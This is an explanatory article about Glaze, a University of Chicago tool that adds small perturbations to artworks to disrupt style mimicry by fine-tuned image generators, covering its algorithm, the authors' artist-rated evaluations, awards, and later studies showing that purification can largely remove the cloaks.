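# Glaze: a tool that alters artists' images so that AI models fail to copy their style

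## What Glaze does and how it computes a style cloak

Glaze is a free program that artists run on digital images of their work before posting them online. It makes small changes that people barely notice, so that an image generator trained on the picture learns a style other than the artist's own. It is meant to counter style mimicry, in which someone uses an image generator to make new pictures in a particular artist's style without the artist's consent. Researchers at the University of Chicago released Glaze in March 2023, and Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) presented the method in *Glaze* at the USENIX Security conference that August.

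### Style mimicry in 2022

Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download and modify, came out in late August 2022. Users could type "a painting in the style of Greg Rutkowski" and get something close to the Polish fantasy painter's work, because the training data included many of his pictures labelled with his name. The same kind of prompt tended to fail for less famous artists, so mimics fine-tuned an existing model by training it further on a small set of one artist's images. Shan and colleagues reported that as few as 20 pieces were enough, and that fine-tuning took 18.3 minutes on average on a GTX 1080, a low-end consumer graphics card.

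The first well-known victim was Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles. On 22 October 2022, according to Sobel in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, a Reddit user posted a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 32 of her illustrations, free for anyone to use. Its maker was Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada, who had used DreamBooth, a fine-tuning technique Google had announced two months earlier. The work took about two and a half hours of rented computing time and cost him less than $2. Baio interviewed both Mengert and Kalu for *Invasive Diffusion* (2022). Mengert found it "invasive" to see her name on the tool and said she would have refused permission. She could not have given permission for some of the pictures, because clients such as Disney owned them. She also thought the copy was poor. She said the model had picked up brush textures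 and some colours, but she did not see herself in the characters.

The Chicago group had earlier worked on protecting people from facial recognition. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presented a program that alters personal photographs so that facial recognition models trained on them misidentify the person. Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator, wrote to the lab in 2022 to ask whether Fawkes could protect her art. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), it could not, but Van Deun mentioned an online town hall that the artist Karla Ortiz was hosting for the Concept Art Association. Ben Zhao, who leads the lab with Heather Zheng, joined the call and offered to help. Ortiz said she would love a tool that produced bananas whenever someone put her name in a prompt.

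Shawn Shan, a doctoral student, coded the algorithm, and Ortiz gave the team her entire catalogue to test it on. The team released Glaze four months after the town hall. Ortiz's painting *Musa Victoriosa* was the first artwork published with Glaze's protection.

### What an image generator does with a picture

The text-to-image models that Glaze targets have three main parts. A feature extractor, also called the encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers that describes its content and style. A generator turns a text caption into the same kind of list, and a decoder turns such a list back into a picture. Training on captioned images adjusts the generator until the numbers it produces from a caption match those the extractor produces from the image. When a user later types a prompt, the generator turns it into numbers and the decoder turns those into a picture.

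Stable Diffusion's generator works by diffusion, which means it starts from random numbers and removes noise from them over many steps, with the prompt guiding each step. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) explain in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* that working on the extractor's compressed numbers instead of pixels reduces the computation needed for training and speeds up generation, while the pictures stay good.

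Fine-tuning repeats the training procedure on a small scale. When Shan and colleagues simulated real mimics, a captioning program wrote a short description of each artwork and the researchers added the artist's name, as in "mountain range by Vincent van Gogh". After enough training steps, the generator associates the name with the region of feature space (the space of all possible lists of numbers) where that artist's pictures lie. The generator learns the style of these pictures only through the extractor. If the extractor's numbers place an artist's charcoal portraits near abstract painting, the generator associates the name with that region, and the decoder produces images closer to abstract painting. Glaze exploits this dependence by adding a small computed change to an image, the style cloak, which greatly shifts the extractor's numbers but barely alters the visible picture.

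### What the artist and the mimic each have

Glaze's threat model, which states in advance what each side can do, assumes that the artist has an ordinary laptop and a public feature extractor, such as the one inside Stable Diffusion. The artist cloaks each image locally and posts only the cloaked version. The cloak can't change the image much, because the posted image also serves as the artist's advertisement.

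The mimic may be a hobbyist or a company the size of OpenAI. Shan and colleagues assume the mimic has the full weights of a well-trained generator, copies of the artist's work and plenty of computing power. They also assume the mimic knows about Glaze and may try to undo it. At first they have Glaze and the mimic use the same extractor, which was realistic when most mimics used Stable Diffusion, but they drop that assumption in later tests.

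In this setup, the artist has to act first, because once a mimic has saved a cloaked picture, the artist cannot improve the cloak on that copy. The protection also applies only to styles the model has not yet learned. The University of Chicago team warns on its web page that Glaze does little or nothing for a style already in the base model, such as impressionism or Van Gogh's.

### Why the older cloaks failed on art

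Fawkes already contained most of the idea. It takes a user's photo x and a photo x_T of somebody else, and looks for a small change δ that brings the features of the altered photo close to those of the stranger:

minimise Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)), subject to |δ| < ρ

Here Φ is the feature extractor, Dist measures the distance between two lists of features, and ρ limits the visible change. A recognition model trained on such photos learns to associate the user's name with the wrong features, so it fails to recognise the user in an ordinary photo.

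Cloaking is easier against face recognition than against image generators. A recognition model sorts faces by identity, so its features hold mostly what distinguishes one person from another. An image generator has to rebuild the whole picture from its features, so they hold the objects, their positions and the colours as well as the style. Shifting all of these by the same amount takes a far larger change to the image, and most of the shift does not protect the style. A cloak that shifts a castle's features towards those of a bowl of fruit uses up the limited change it can make to the image on content, which does not matter to a mimic who wants the artist's style.

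Shan and colleagues tested how much this matters by adapting three earlier systems to art, giving each the same feature extractor and the same limit on visible change as Glaze. For Fawkes, they used a random artwork by a different artist as the target. LowKey, another face-protection tool, has no target and pushes the features as far as possible from where they started. PhotoGuard, by Salman and colleagues, protects photos against AI editing by making the encoder represent them as something useless, such as a plain grey image. Fawkes did best of the three, but only 41.0% of the artists who judged the results rated its protection "successful" or "very successful", compared with more than 93% for Glaze.

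The comparison is fair to Fawkes but somewhat less fair to PhotoGuard. Shan and colleagues implemented PhotoGuard as shrinking the feature vector towards zero, whereas Salman and colleagues describe aiming at a chosen target, such as the grey image. They also have a stronger version that works through the whole diffusion process and aims at the final output. It needs so much memory that they could run it through only a few diffusion steps, and *MIRAGE* (2026), a later paper on protecting images from AI editing, gives this memory requirement as the reason much of the field has concentrated on the encoder. Glaze works on the encoder too. The test is therefore good evidence that removing features indiscriminately is a poor way to hide a style, but weaker evidence about how well PhotoGuard's approach could work at its best.

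### The algorithm

Glaze can change an image only by a limited amount, so it needs to concentrate those changes on style. Nobody has a mathematical definition of artistic style that would let Glaze pick out the features that encode it, and any definition would probably vary between styles, since impressionism likely has more to do with colour and cubism with shape. Shan and colleagues instead use style transfer, a technique that repaints an existing picture in another style and leaves its subject and layout roughly as they were. The original and the repainted copy differ mainly in style, so the difference between their features gives the direction in which to change the original. In UChicago News' *UChicago scientists develop new tool to protect artists from AI mimicry*, Zhao describes this as "letting the model teach us" which parts of an image belong to the style.

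A toy example shows why a repainted copy of an artwork makes a better target than a random painting. Suppose features had only two numbers, the first for content and the second for style, and the limit on visible change allowed a move of length 4. If the artwork sat at (5, 1), a repainted copy of the same scene might sit at (5, 9). Moving straight towards the copy takes the artwork to (5, 5), so the whole move changes style. A random painting, the kind of target the adapted Fawkes used, might sit at (−3, 9). Moving towards it takes the artwork to about (2.2, 3.8), which changes style by only 2.8 units and content by the same amount. Real features have thousands of numbers and do not divide so neatly, but the more of them describe content, the more of the allowed change a random target diverts from style.

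The procedure has three steps.

To choose a target style, Glaze computes the average position of the artist's works in feature space, and does the same for a few images in each candidate style. In the paper, the candidates were 1,119 styles from WikiArt, a public collection of paintings, with labels such as "Impressionism painting by Monet". Glaze ranks the styles by distance from the artist's average and picks one at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles, a pool of about 280.

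The lower cut-off excludes styles too similar to the artist's own to give any protection. Untrained viewers often confuse impressionism with Fauvism, for example, so if cloaking shifted a model's imitations of an impressionist towards Fauvism, they would still look successful. Shan and colleagues give no reason for the upper cut-off, but perhaps a small cloak cannot move an image far enough towards the most distant styles to be useful. They advise using the same target style for all of an artist's work, so that every cloaked picture pulls the model in the same direction.

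Glaze uses a style-transfer model to repaint each artwork in the target style. Stable Diffusion can do this when given the artwork and a prompt naming the style, so one model can serve as both the style-transfer model and the feature extractor. Glaze uses the repainted copy only to guide the next step, and the artist never posts it.

**Computing the cloak.** Glaze then searches for the change to the original that makes this expression as small as possible:

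‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the original artwork and δ the cloak, so x + δ is the image the artist will post.
- T is the target style, and Ω(x, T) is the artwork repainted in that style.
- Φ is the feature extractor. Φ(x + δ) and Φ(Ω(x, T)) are the features of the cloaked image and of the repainted copy.
- ‖ · ‖² is the squared distance between the two: subtract the lists number by number, square the differences and add them up.
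- LPIPS(δ) measures how different the cloaked image looks from the original. LPIPS stands for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, a measure that researchers fitted to human judgements of how alike two images look. Zero means no difference.
- p is the perturbation budget, the limit on how visible the cloak may be. The paper's standard value is 0.05.
- α sets how heavily the expression penalises a cloak that goes over the budget.

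The first term gets smaller as the features the extractor computes for the cloaked image get closer to those of the repainted image. The second term is zero until the visible change exceeds p. Suppose p is 0.05. A cloak with an LPIPS of 0.04 is within the budget, so max(0.04 − 0.05, 0) is zero and only the feature distance counts. A cloak with an LPIPS of 0.08 is over by 0.03, which adds 0.03α to the total. The second cloak therefore has a lower total only if its squared feature distance is smaller than the first's by more than 0.03α. This makes the budget a soft limit, though a large α makes it close to a hard one.

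The search works like training a neural network, except that Glaze adjusts the picture and keeps the extractor fixed. At each step, it works out which small change in the pixels would lower the total, then makes that change. The version in the paper runs 500 steps, which took an average of 1.2 minutes per artwork on a Titan RTX graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary Intel i7 processor.

Glaze uses LPIPS to limit how much a cloak can change an image. Much earlier work, including PhotoGuard, instead capped the change to any single pixel. That cap is simple to compute but matches human vision only loosely, since people notice a faint pattern in a clear sky much sooner than the same pattern in foliage. LPIPS reduces this problem, but the Chicago team acknowledges that cloaks are still easier to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

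### Why a small shift might be enough

With a limit this tight, the cloak rarely moves the image all the way to the target style. Hill, in *This tool could protect artists from AI-generated art that steals their style* (2023), wrote that if Ortiz's work were cloaked with Jackson Pollock's style as the target, a mimic would get a hybrid of the two painters' styles. Shan and colleagues give two reasons for thinking a hybrid is enough protection.

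An image generator's output varies continuously with its features, so any shift in what it has learned about a style changes the pictures it draws, and even a weakened cloak leaves some trace in them. A face recogniser, by contrast, picks one name from a list, and a modest shift in the features may lower its confidence without changing the name. Continuous variation also has a drawback for the artist, because anything that shrinks the shift moves the output gradually back towards the true style, and there is no threshold past which the artist is safe.

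Their other reason is that a copy must be both good and recognisable to be worth having to a mimic, and a realist portrait with patches of thick Van Gogh brushwork is neither. This is a claim about what people will accept, and no property of the model guarantees it. The Mengert case casts some doubt on it. Mengert thought the copy missed what made her work hers, but Kalu still released it under her name. On its web page, the Chicago team lists "low quality synthetic copies" among the harms to artists, because they dilute a reputation. A cloak that spoils the likeness may well save a commission that would have gone to the mimic without keeping bad imitations from circulating under the artist's name.

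### Why a cloak is not a watermark

Glaze's style cloak acts during training, when the mimic's own software runs the picture through the feature extractor and gets numbers that represent the wrong style. People often mistake the cloak for a watermark, a mark or message added to a picture to find it again later, and expect a screenshot or a little cropping to remove it. A watermark works only while it stays readable, but the cloak carries no message and no program has to detect it.

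Glaze computes each cloak from the particular artwork and its repainted copy, so there is no one fixed pattern to look for. Partly for this reason, the University of Chicago team says that taking a screenshot, resizing, compressing, smoothing or adding noise does not break the protection. The design makes this plausible for simple processing that ignores how the cloak works, but it does not ensure protection against a mimic who studies the method and builds a tool to reverse it.

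## The authors' case that Glaze protects artists

Shan and colleagues argue that judging whether a picture copies someone's style is so subjective that only professional artists can do it reliably. They therefore ran two surveys that asked artists what they thought of AI mimicry and had them rate how well Glaze prevented it. The results apply to Glaze as it was in 2023, tested against image generators available at the end of 2022.

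### The two surveys

The first survey included 1,156 artists. The paper also reports a total of 1,207 responses, and the difference is roughly the 4% of respondents who belonged to the art community but were not artists. A follow-up went to 151 people from the first survey who had volunteered for a longer session. Of the respondents, 62% reported five years' experience or less. Respondents were split almost evenly between full-time artists and those who worked part-time or freelance.

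Almost all the artists surveyed (97%) expected AI mimicry to reduce some artists' job security, and 88% thought it would discourage new students. Asked about their own jobs, 24% said AI art had already affected their security, and another 53% expected it to within three years. Over 95% posted their work online. Of these, 53% had cut back or taken work down, or expected to, and 55% of that group thought doing so would significantly affect their careers.

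The team also showed respondents original works by 23 artists beside a model's imitations. Of the respondents, 77% considered the imitations successful or very successful, and another 19% considered them somewhat successful. Several artists said they could spot differences up close but doubted that the public would. Most were particularly concerned that companies had scraped their work without permission or payment, and one said they would have "no problem" with the technology if artists were asked and paid.

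These percentages probably overstate how worried artists in general were. A few professional artists circulated the survey through their own networks, including the Concept Art Association, which had raised more than $200,000 to fight AI art. This selection matters less for judging Glaze because worried artists are the most likely to use it, though they also had reason to hope it worked.

### How the team tested the cloaks

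Four living artists each supplied between 26 and 34 private works. The team used perceptual hashing, which finds near-copies of an image, to confirm that none of these works appeared in the public datasets used to train image generators. It also took 30 works by each of 195 historical artists, such as Monet and Van Gogh, from WikiArt. The generators had already trained on some of the historical artists' work, so these artists were meant to be the harder cases.

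The researchers then tried to copy each artist's style themselves. For each artist, they fine-tuned a generator on 80% of the works, using captions that included the artist's name, and kept the rest for testing. They did this with both the original images and cloaked ones. They then prompted the resulting models with the captions of the held-back works and generated five pictures per caption. For a historical artist, that meant training on 24 works and producing 30 imitations from the captions of the other six. They used two generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL·E-mega, which is an open-source model based on OpenAI's first DALL·E.

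Their main measure was the artist-rated protection success rate. Participants saw four imitations and four genuine works by the same artist, then rated Glaze's protection on a five-point scale from "not successful at all" to "very successful". The rate is the share who chose "successful" or "very successful". At least ten people rated each mimicry attempt, but the ratings covered only 13 artists: the four living ones and nine historical ones chosen at random.

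To cover all 199 artists, the team added an automatic measure called CLIP-based genre shift. CLIP is a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. The researchers gave it 40 genre names and calculated the share of imitations whose three best-matching genres did not include the artist's own. For genuine works, the top three included the right genre about 95% of the time. The measure can detect a shift from impressionism to cubism, but it cannot distinguish between two impressionists and does not assess picture quality.

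### The main results

In tests on Stable Diffusion with the standard perturbation budget of 0.05, artists rated Glaze's protection a success 94.3% of the time for work by living artists and 93.3% for work by historical ones. Without Glaze, the rates were 4.6% and 4.2%.

| Generator | Artists | Rated success without Glaze | Rated success with Glaze | Genre shift without Glaze | Genre shift with Glaze |
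|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Living | 4.6% | 94.3% | 2.4% | 96.4% |
| Stable Diffusion | Historical | 4.2% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 96.0% |
| DALL·E-mega | Living | 31.9% | 97.4% | 6.4% | 97.4% |
| DALL·E-mega | Historical | 29.8% | 96.8% | 5.8% | 97.1% |

The Stable Diffusion results are strong evidence that cloaks disrupt this particular way of copying a style. The training procedure was the same with and without cloaks, the results differed by about 90 percentage points, and the automatic measure agreed with the human ratings.

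The DALL·E-mega results show a weakness in the ratings, because participants judged the protection successful in about 30% of cases where there was none. Shan and colleagues attribute this to DALL·E-mega's poorer pictures, and they counted a poor picture as a success for Glaze because a mimic has little use for it. That is reasonable from an artist's point of view, but it makes the success rate depend partly on the quality of the generator's pictures. A mimic with a better generator or training procedure might therefore lower the rate without countering the cloak.

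The wording of the question may also have raised Glaze's scores. The team asked participants to rate how well the protection worked, instead of asking whether the pictures would pass for the artist's work. Participants didn't approve everything, since they gave low scores to uncloaked images on Stable Diffusion, and the measure counted middling answers against Glaze. Still, a participant who hoped the tool worked could easily have rated the protection a success when an imitation was close but flawed. A blind comparison would have avoided this by having people choose the better likeness from two pictures without knowing which came from a model trained on cloaked images.

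The high score for historical artists is hard to reconcile with the team's warning that Glaze does little to protect styles a generator has already learned. The test design may explain the score, because the researchers fine-tuned the model on cloaked pictures captioned with the artist's name, which could have overwritten some of the model's earlier associations with that name. A real mimic who wanted a Van Gogh could prompt the original model without fine-tuning it.

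Mimics often generate many pictures and keep the best, so the team also generated 100 from each prompt. In 4.3% of cases, at least one of the 100 fell within the artist's genre. These pictures tended to be lower quality, and more than 94.1% of the artists who judged them still considered the protection successful.

### How visible a cloak artists would accept

A larger perturbation budget protects better but leaves more visible marks. To find out how much visible change artists would tolerate, the researchers showed each of 1,156 survey participants three random pairs of original and cloaked works and asked whether they would post the cloaked version on their own website. More than 92% were willing or very willing at a budget of 0.05, compared with 32.8% at 0.2, where the cloak is plainly visible.

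Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the artist-rated success rate on Stable Diffusion only from 93.3% to 96.1%, while artists' willingness to use the cloak fell by about 60 percentage points. This makes 0.05 look like a sensible standard, and the team used it for its other experiments. However, the comparison assumes that the mimic doesn't try to undo the cloak. A stronger cloak might be worth more against someone who does.

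The researchers were surprised that even a third of artists would accept the strongest cloak. Shan told the University of Chicago that artists accept large changes because losing their style would be devastating. More than 80% said they already protected their online work in more disruptive ways, such as watermarks or posting at low resolution. Over 88% said they would like to use Glaze. These answers concern sample pictures, and artists might be less tolerant of marks on their own work.

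### Less favourable conditions

To test Glaze when it and the mimic use different feature extractors, the team cloaked works with two extractors other than the mimic's, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the cloaked works. One extractor had a different architecture from the mimic's, and the other also had different training data. The artist-rated success rate stayed above 90.2%, though it was slightly lower when both the architecture and the data differed. Large models tend to learn similar features, which would explain why a cloak made for one still affects another.

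Most working artists already have unprotected pictures online, so the researchers also tested training sets that mixed cloaked and uncloaked works. Imitations grew closer to the artist's style as the share of uncloaked works rose. When only a quarter of the works were cloaked, 87.2% of raters still judged the protection successful.

Many artists would take more than a year to cloak even a quarter of their online work. Shan and colleagues asked participants how many works they had online and how many they expected to add each year. Among those with work online, a little over 40% expected to add more than 25% of their current total annually. If such an artist began cloaking everything new, just over 20% of their online work might be cloaked after a year, and most of the others would have less. A mimic could also train only on the older pictures. The team reports, however, that more than 81%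 of artists said their style had changed over their career, and half of these were less concerned about theft of their old styles.

The researchers also uploaded works by four living and 19 historical artists to scenario.gg, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's pictures. They did not know which generator or training method it used. Artist-rated protection success was above 92.1% with Glaze and no higher than 7.2% without it. This is useful evidence because, unlike in the other tests, the team did not design the mimic's procedure. But scenario.gg was not trying to bypass Glaze, and its copies of unprotected art were somewhat weaker than the team's own, probably because it trained for fewer steps.

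### The team's attempts to defeat its own cloak

Shan and colleagues then assumed a mimic who knew exactly how Glaze worked and had the same feature extractor. They tested several countermeasures on the 13 artists from the human ratings. Artist-rated success stayed above 85% in every test that measured it.

The simplest countermeasure was to add random noise to the cloaked images, or compress them heavily as JPEG files, before fine-tuning. Either treatment might mask a small cloak. But a model trained on noisy or degraded pictures learns to produce similar ones, and artists counted these as failed imitations. Glaze's protection success rate stayed above 87.4%. When the researchers then ran denoising or upscaling software on the model's output, the rate fell slightly further but stayed above 85.3%. They cleaned up the generated pictures only after the model had learned from damaged images.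 A mimic could instead restore the training images before fine-tuning, which would be a different attack.

A more elaborate countermeasure came from research on face recognition, where Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had found a way to defeat Fawkes and LowKey. Applied to art, the mimic makes many pairs of original and cloaked pictures with Glaze and trains the feature extractor to minimise

‖Φ(x_cloaked) − Φ(x_org)‖²

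where x_org is an original picture, x_cloaked is its cloaked version and Φ gives the extractor's features. The smaller this distance becomes, the less difference the cloak makes. Because the training changes the whole feature space, the mimic then has to retrain the generator and decoder to work with it.

This weakened the influence of the target style on the imitations but also made them much worse as pictures, and the protection success rate, as rated by artists, stayed above 88.7%. With longer training, the rate fell and then rose again. The researchers attribute the rise to declining picture quality, so a higher rate in this test did not mean that the cloak was working better. They also tried training a new extractor that would remove the cloak's effect while keeping the original feature space, so that the generator would not need retraining, and reported that this failed too.

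The team left genre shift out of the countermeasure tests because it does not measure picture quality. The reason is sound, but it means that the tests where quality mattered most relied on ratings that combined quality with style. These ratings show that artists disliked the imitations these methods produced. They are weaker evidence of whether a mimic could remove the cloak and keep the picture intact, which independent researchers later tried to do.

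A mimic might also try to find the cloaked pictures and discard them. The researchers trained a detector on 20 genuine works by an artist and used it to flag images that looked out of place. On the work of the four living artists, it found fewer than 53% of the cloaked images, and fewer than 65% of the images it flagged were cloaked.

People began attacking Glaze within three months of its release, and the paper describes the two most serious attempts. One used PEZ, a method that can imitate a style from a single image. The other repeatedly smoothed the cloaked images to remove the added changes. Shan and colleagues reported that Glaze withstood both, but supported this with example pictures rather than ratings from artists. At that point they had not seen a successful attack.

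### Limits the authors state

The paper acknowledges that Glaze cannot protect copies of pictures already in circulation. Established artists are in the worst position, because their styles tend to be stable and mimics have already downloaded much of their work. They can keep newer pictures out of a mimic's training data, but for older ones they have to rely on art websites to offer opt-outs and removal.

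Shan and colleagues also warn that a future countermeasure might defeat any cloak, including those on pictures artists have already posted. They write that they are "under no illusion" that Glaze will last, and present it as a first step that might give artists some protection while laws and regulation catch up. They say they repeated this warning on the download page, on Twitter and in emails to artists.

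### Awards

Glaze has received several awards for its research and its usefulness to artists. None of the awarding bodies reports trying to remove a cloak itself. The USENIX Security conference gave Shan and colleagues a Distinguished Paper Award and a share of the 2023 Internet Defense Prize, which USENIX says rewards research that "meaningfully makes the internet more secure". Meta funds the prize, but USENIX (2021) announced that its own awards committee would choose the winners independently from 2022.

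TIME gave Glaze one of 50 special mentions in its Best Inventions of 2023, alongside a main list of 200 inventions. The magazine's editors considered originality, efficacy, ambition and impact, according to the introduction reproduced in beSpacific's *The Best Inventions of 2023*.

The Glaze Project also lists a 2023 Chicago Innovation Award, a regional award for new products and services. Chicago Innovation currently asks judges to consider whether a product fills an unmet need, how unusual it is, what value it gives users and what evidence there is of market acceptance.

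In 2024, MIT Technology Review put Shan on its Innovators Under 35 list and named him Innovator of the Year, an award its newsroom gives for a contribution to the winner's field and the potential for more impact (MIT Technology Review, 2025). The magazine's *Shawn Shan* (2024) credits him with both Glaze and Nightshade, the team's later tool for disrupting models that train on images without permission. It mentions several attempts to break the protection but does not assess them. Forbes named Shan, Cryan and Wenger to its 30 Under 30 list for 2024 for their work on Glaze, in a category for consumer technology that improves everyday life (University of Chicago, *Three UChicago PhD Students from the Department of Computer Science*).

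## The critics' case that the protection can be removed

The main argument against Glaze predates the tool. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues made the same argument against the face-protection tools Fawkes and LowKey.

### The artist has to act first

A Fawkes user alters a photo once, before posting it. The alteration then has to fool every model that anyone later trains on that photo, including models built by people who have studied the tool and models that use techniques invented years afterwards. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that a company can defeat the alteration without knowing about it, by keeping the photos it has scraped and waiting for computer vision to improve. They concluded that there would be no real arms race, because users cannot improve the protection on a photo that a company has already saved.

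Artists face the same problem as Fawkes users. An artist can cloak a picture again with a newer version of Glaze and repost it, but the older copy may survive in a web archive or on a mimic's computer. Artists are somewhat better off in one respect, because they can change their style more easily than people can change their faces.

The argument shows that any cloak might eventually fail, as the Glaze team said in 2023, but not whether a mimic could remove one now or how much skill that would take. Several groups have since tested this using purification, which means processing a protected image to remove the cloak before training a model on it.

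### IMPRESS and the Glaze team's reply

*IMPRESS* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented the first purification method designed for tools like Glaze. An image generator can normally encode a clean picture and decode it again with little change. But the encoder represents a cloaked picture as something closer to the target style, so decoding it produces a noticeably different picture. IMPRESS uses this mismatch to guide the removal of the cloak.

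The researchers fine-tuned an image generator on 24 works by each of several WikiArt artists. Like the Glaze team, they then checked whether the artist's own genre was among the three that CLIP ranked highest for each imitation. It was for 90.8% of imitations from clean art, 42.5% from cloaked art and 87.0% from purified art. With a second automatic classifier, the figures were 95.4%, 42.9% and 82.3%.

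The cloaks in this test seem to have given weak protection even before IMPRESS was applied. In the 2023 Glaze paper, only about 4% of imitations of historical artists stayed in the right genre after cloaking, compared with 42.5% here. Cao and colleagues wrote their own version of Glaze from an April 2023 draft of the paper. Their cloaks may have been weaker than those made by the original tool, or their training procedure may have been less sensitive to cloaking. Either way, IMPRESS probably had an easier task than it would have in the Glaze team's set-up.

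The researchers also tried to build a cloak that would resist IMPRESS by adding a penalty to Glaze's objective for any mismatch between a picture and its decoded version. At the penalty setting they judged best, 81.9% of imitations still matched the right genre after purification. At the heaviest setting, 77.1% did so even before purification, so the cloak barely worked. The researchers suspect that the two goals conflict, because Glaze needs the model to misrepresent the picture, and a misrepresented picture usually decodes badly. They tested only one repair, on a re-implementation of Glaze, but the result suggests that the weakness would be hard to fix.

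In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested the IMPRESS code, which its authors had shared before publication. They objected that Monet and Van Gogh were poor test cases because the generator could already imitate their styles. When they used IMPRESS on cloaked work by Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the imitations had many visible flaws. Imitations of Ivan Shishkin and Ivan Aivazovsky, historical painters whose work has smoother surfaces, were also poor. IMPRESS also blurred pictures that had never been cloaked.

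The Glaze team also objected that CLIP ignores picture quality, so a method that ruins a picture while removing its cloak can still score well. The criticism is fair, and the team had already stopped using the measure for its own updates in October 2023. But the team's reply relied on a handful of example pictures, which nobody outside the team rated. The team explained that ordinary online raters often lack the expertise to judge mimicry and that hiring professional artists can be too expensive. Without outside ratings, it remained unclear whether imitations made from purified art would convince people.

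Shan and colleagues also suggested that removing a cloak might violate US copyright law, which bans circumventing technical measures that control access to a work, but they did not try to settle the question.

### Hönig and colleagues' comparison

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) used human judges to test Glaze alongside Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, two other tools that alter images to disrupt training. Two of the four researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had worked on the 2021 face-recognition paper. The Glaze team was unable to share its code, so the researchers used the released Windows program, version 1.1.1, set to maximum protection.

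The researchers chose five historical artists and five contemporary ones who were unlikely to feature heavily in the generator's training data. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 cloaked pictures and generated images from ten prompts, then did the same with uncloaked pictures. Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared an image from each model. In one study they chose the better-looking image, and in another the one closer to the artist's style, ignoring flaws in quality.

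The success rate is the share of votes that went to the model trained on protected art:

success rate = (votes for the imitation from protected art) / (10 prompts × 5 raters)

If 20 of an artist's 50 votes went to the imitations made from protected art, the rate would be 40%. A rate of 50% means that raters had no overall preference, and a rate near zero means that the protection made the imitations consistently worse. A rate of 40% therefore means that imitations made from protected art did only slightly worse than those made from the originals, not that four in ten imitations succeeded.

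| How the mimic used the cloaked art | Preferred for quality | Preferred for style |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt to remove the cloak | 22.2% | 30.8% |
| Best single removal method | 39.4% | 41.6% |
| Best of four methods, chosen for each image | 56.6% | 51.2% |

The best single method used ordinary image-processing software that predated Glaze. It needed no access to the generator's inner workings, so a mimic could use it with a commercial fine-tuning service. A more complex method based on IMPRESS was not significantly better. Hönig and colleagues note that earlier papers, including the Glaze team's, had found similar methods ineffective in tests, but small changes were enough to make them work.

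In these results, purification also did not depend on the generator already knowing the style, which answers one of the Glaze team's objections to IMPRESS. The best method had a success rate of 43.5% for contemporary artists and 42.2% for historical ones, apparently averaged over the three tools.

The best-of-four figures favor the mimic, who got four attempts at each image while the model trained on clean art got one. Human raters also decided which attempt was best, and if the same votes both picked the winner and scored it, luck would raise the result. For example, if four equally good methods would each win 40% of votes in the long run, and each comparison had five independent votes, taking the best result each time would give an average of about 62%. A rate just over 50% is therefore weak evidence that purified art works as well as the originals, although a real mimic can also try several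 methods and keep the best picture. The single-method figures are more reliable, and they already show that most of the protection had gone.

### Why Glaze did so much worse than in 2023

Glaze appeared weaker than its creators had reported, even against mimics who made no attempt to remove the cloak. In the Glaze team's 2023 tests on Stable Diffusion, artists rated the protection a success more than 93% of the time. Hönig and colleagues used the 2023 ratings to estimate how often an imitation made from cloaked art should beat one made from clean art in their own study. Mimicry had failed in about 4% of cases with clean art and succeeded in about 6% with cloaked art. If the imitation from cloaked art can win only when it succeeds or its rival fails, it should win at most 10% of comparisons. In the new study, it won 22.2% on quality and 30.8% on style.

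Part of the difference comes from the fine-tuning. Hönig and colleagues used a standard public script, chosen without Glaze in mind, and compared it with the Glaze team's script on the same cloaked pictures by a contemporary artist. The imitations were badly distorted with the Glaze team's script and much less so with the public one, which also produced better imitations from clean art. The scripts differed in software library, settings and apparently model version, although both papers list Stable Diffusion 2.1. This is only one example, but the artist and the cloaks were the same, so the change in training is the likely cause of the difference in distortion.

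A serious problem for Glaze is that artists cannot control how a mimic trains a model. A mimic who happens to use a different training script could get past much of the protection.

Raters in the two studies also answered different questions. In the 2023 study, artists rated how well the protection had worked and could count any poor picture as a success for Glaze. The Mechanical Turk raters had to choose between two pictures, so a weak imitation could be chosen if the other was also weak. The 10% ceiling assumes that people choose according to whether they think the mimicry succeeded. A rater might instead choose the better-looking picture even though it missed the artist's style, which would push the rate above 10% without any change in the cloak. The studies do not show how much of the gap comes from the different questions and how much from the different training.

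### How far the study's results apply

Results varied widely among the ten artists tested, who were too few to show which styles Glaze protects best. The protections held up best for artists whose work the generator copied badly even from unprotected images. Hönig and colleagues examined cases where all five raters preferred the imitation made from unprotected art to one made with the best removal method. In many of these, neither imitation matched the artist's style, but the removal method had still produced a clear image without the cloak's distortions. Some of the apparent protection therefore came from the generator's limits, which a better generator might not have. Artists cannot check in advance how well Glaze will work for them.

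The raters were not artists. The researchers approached artists, but most were reluctant to join a study that might expose weaknesses in the tools. A few agreed that the methods worked on their own styles, but too few for a statistical result. Hönig and colleagues argue that lay judgements still matter because ordinary people buy art. This is reasonable for an artist worried about losing buyers among the general public, but less convincing for one who works for art directors, who may notice differences that a paid online rater misses.

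The Glaze team released version 2.0 after the user study had finished. Hönig and colleagues tried their methods on it and reported that they still worked, but they tested only one artist's images and ran no user study on the new version. Their test makes it doubtful that 2.0 fixed the problem, but doesn't show whether 2.0 made removal harder on average.

### The Glaze team's reply on lost detail

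In a note on the study, the Glaze team thanked the researchers for disclosing the attack before publication and confirmed much of the result. In the team's own tests, the best method significantly weakened version 1 cloaks and had some effect on version 2.0.

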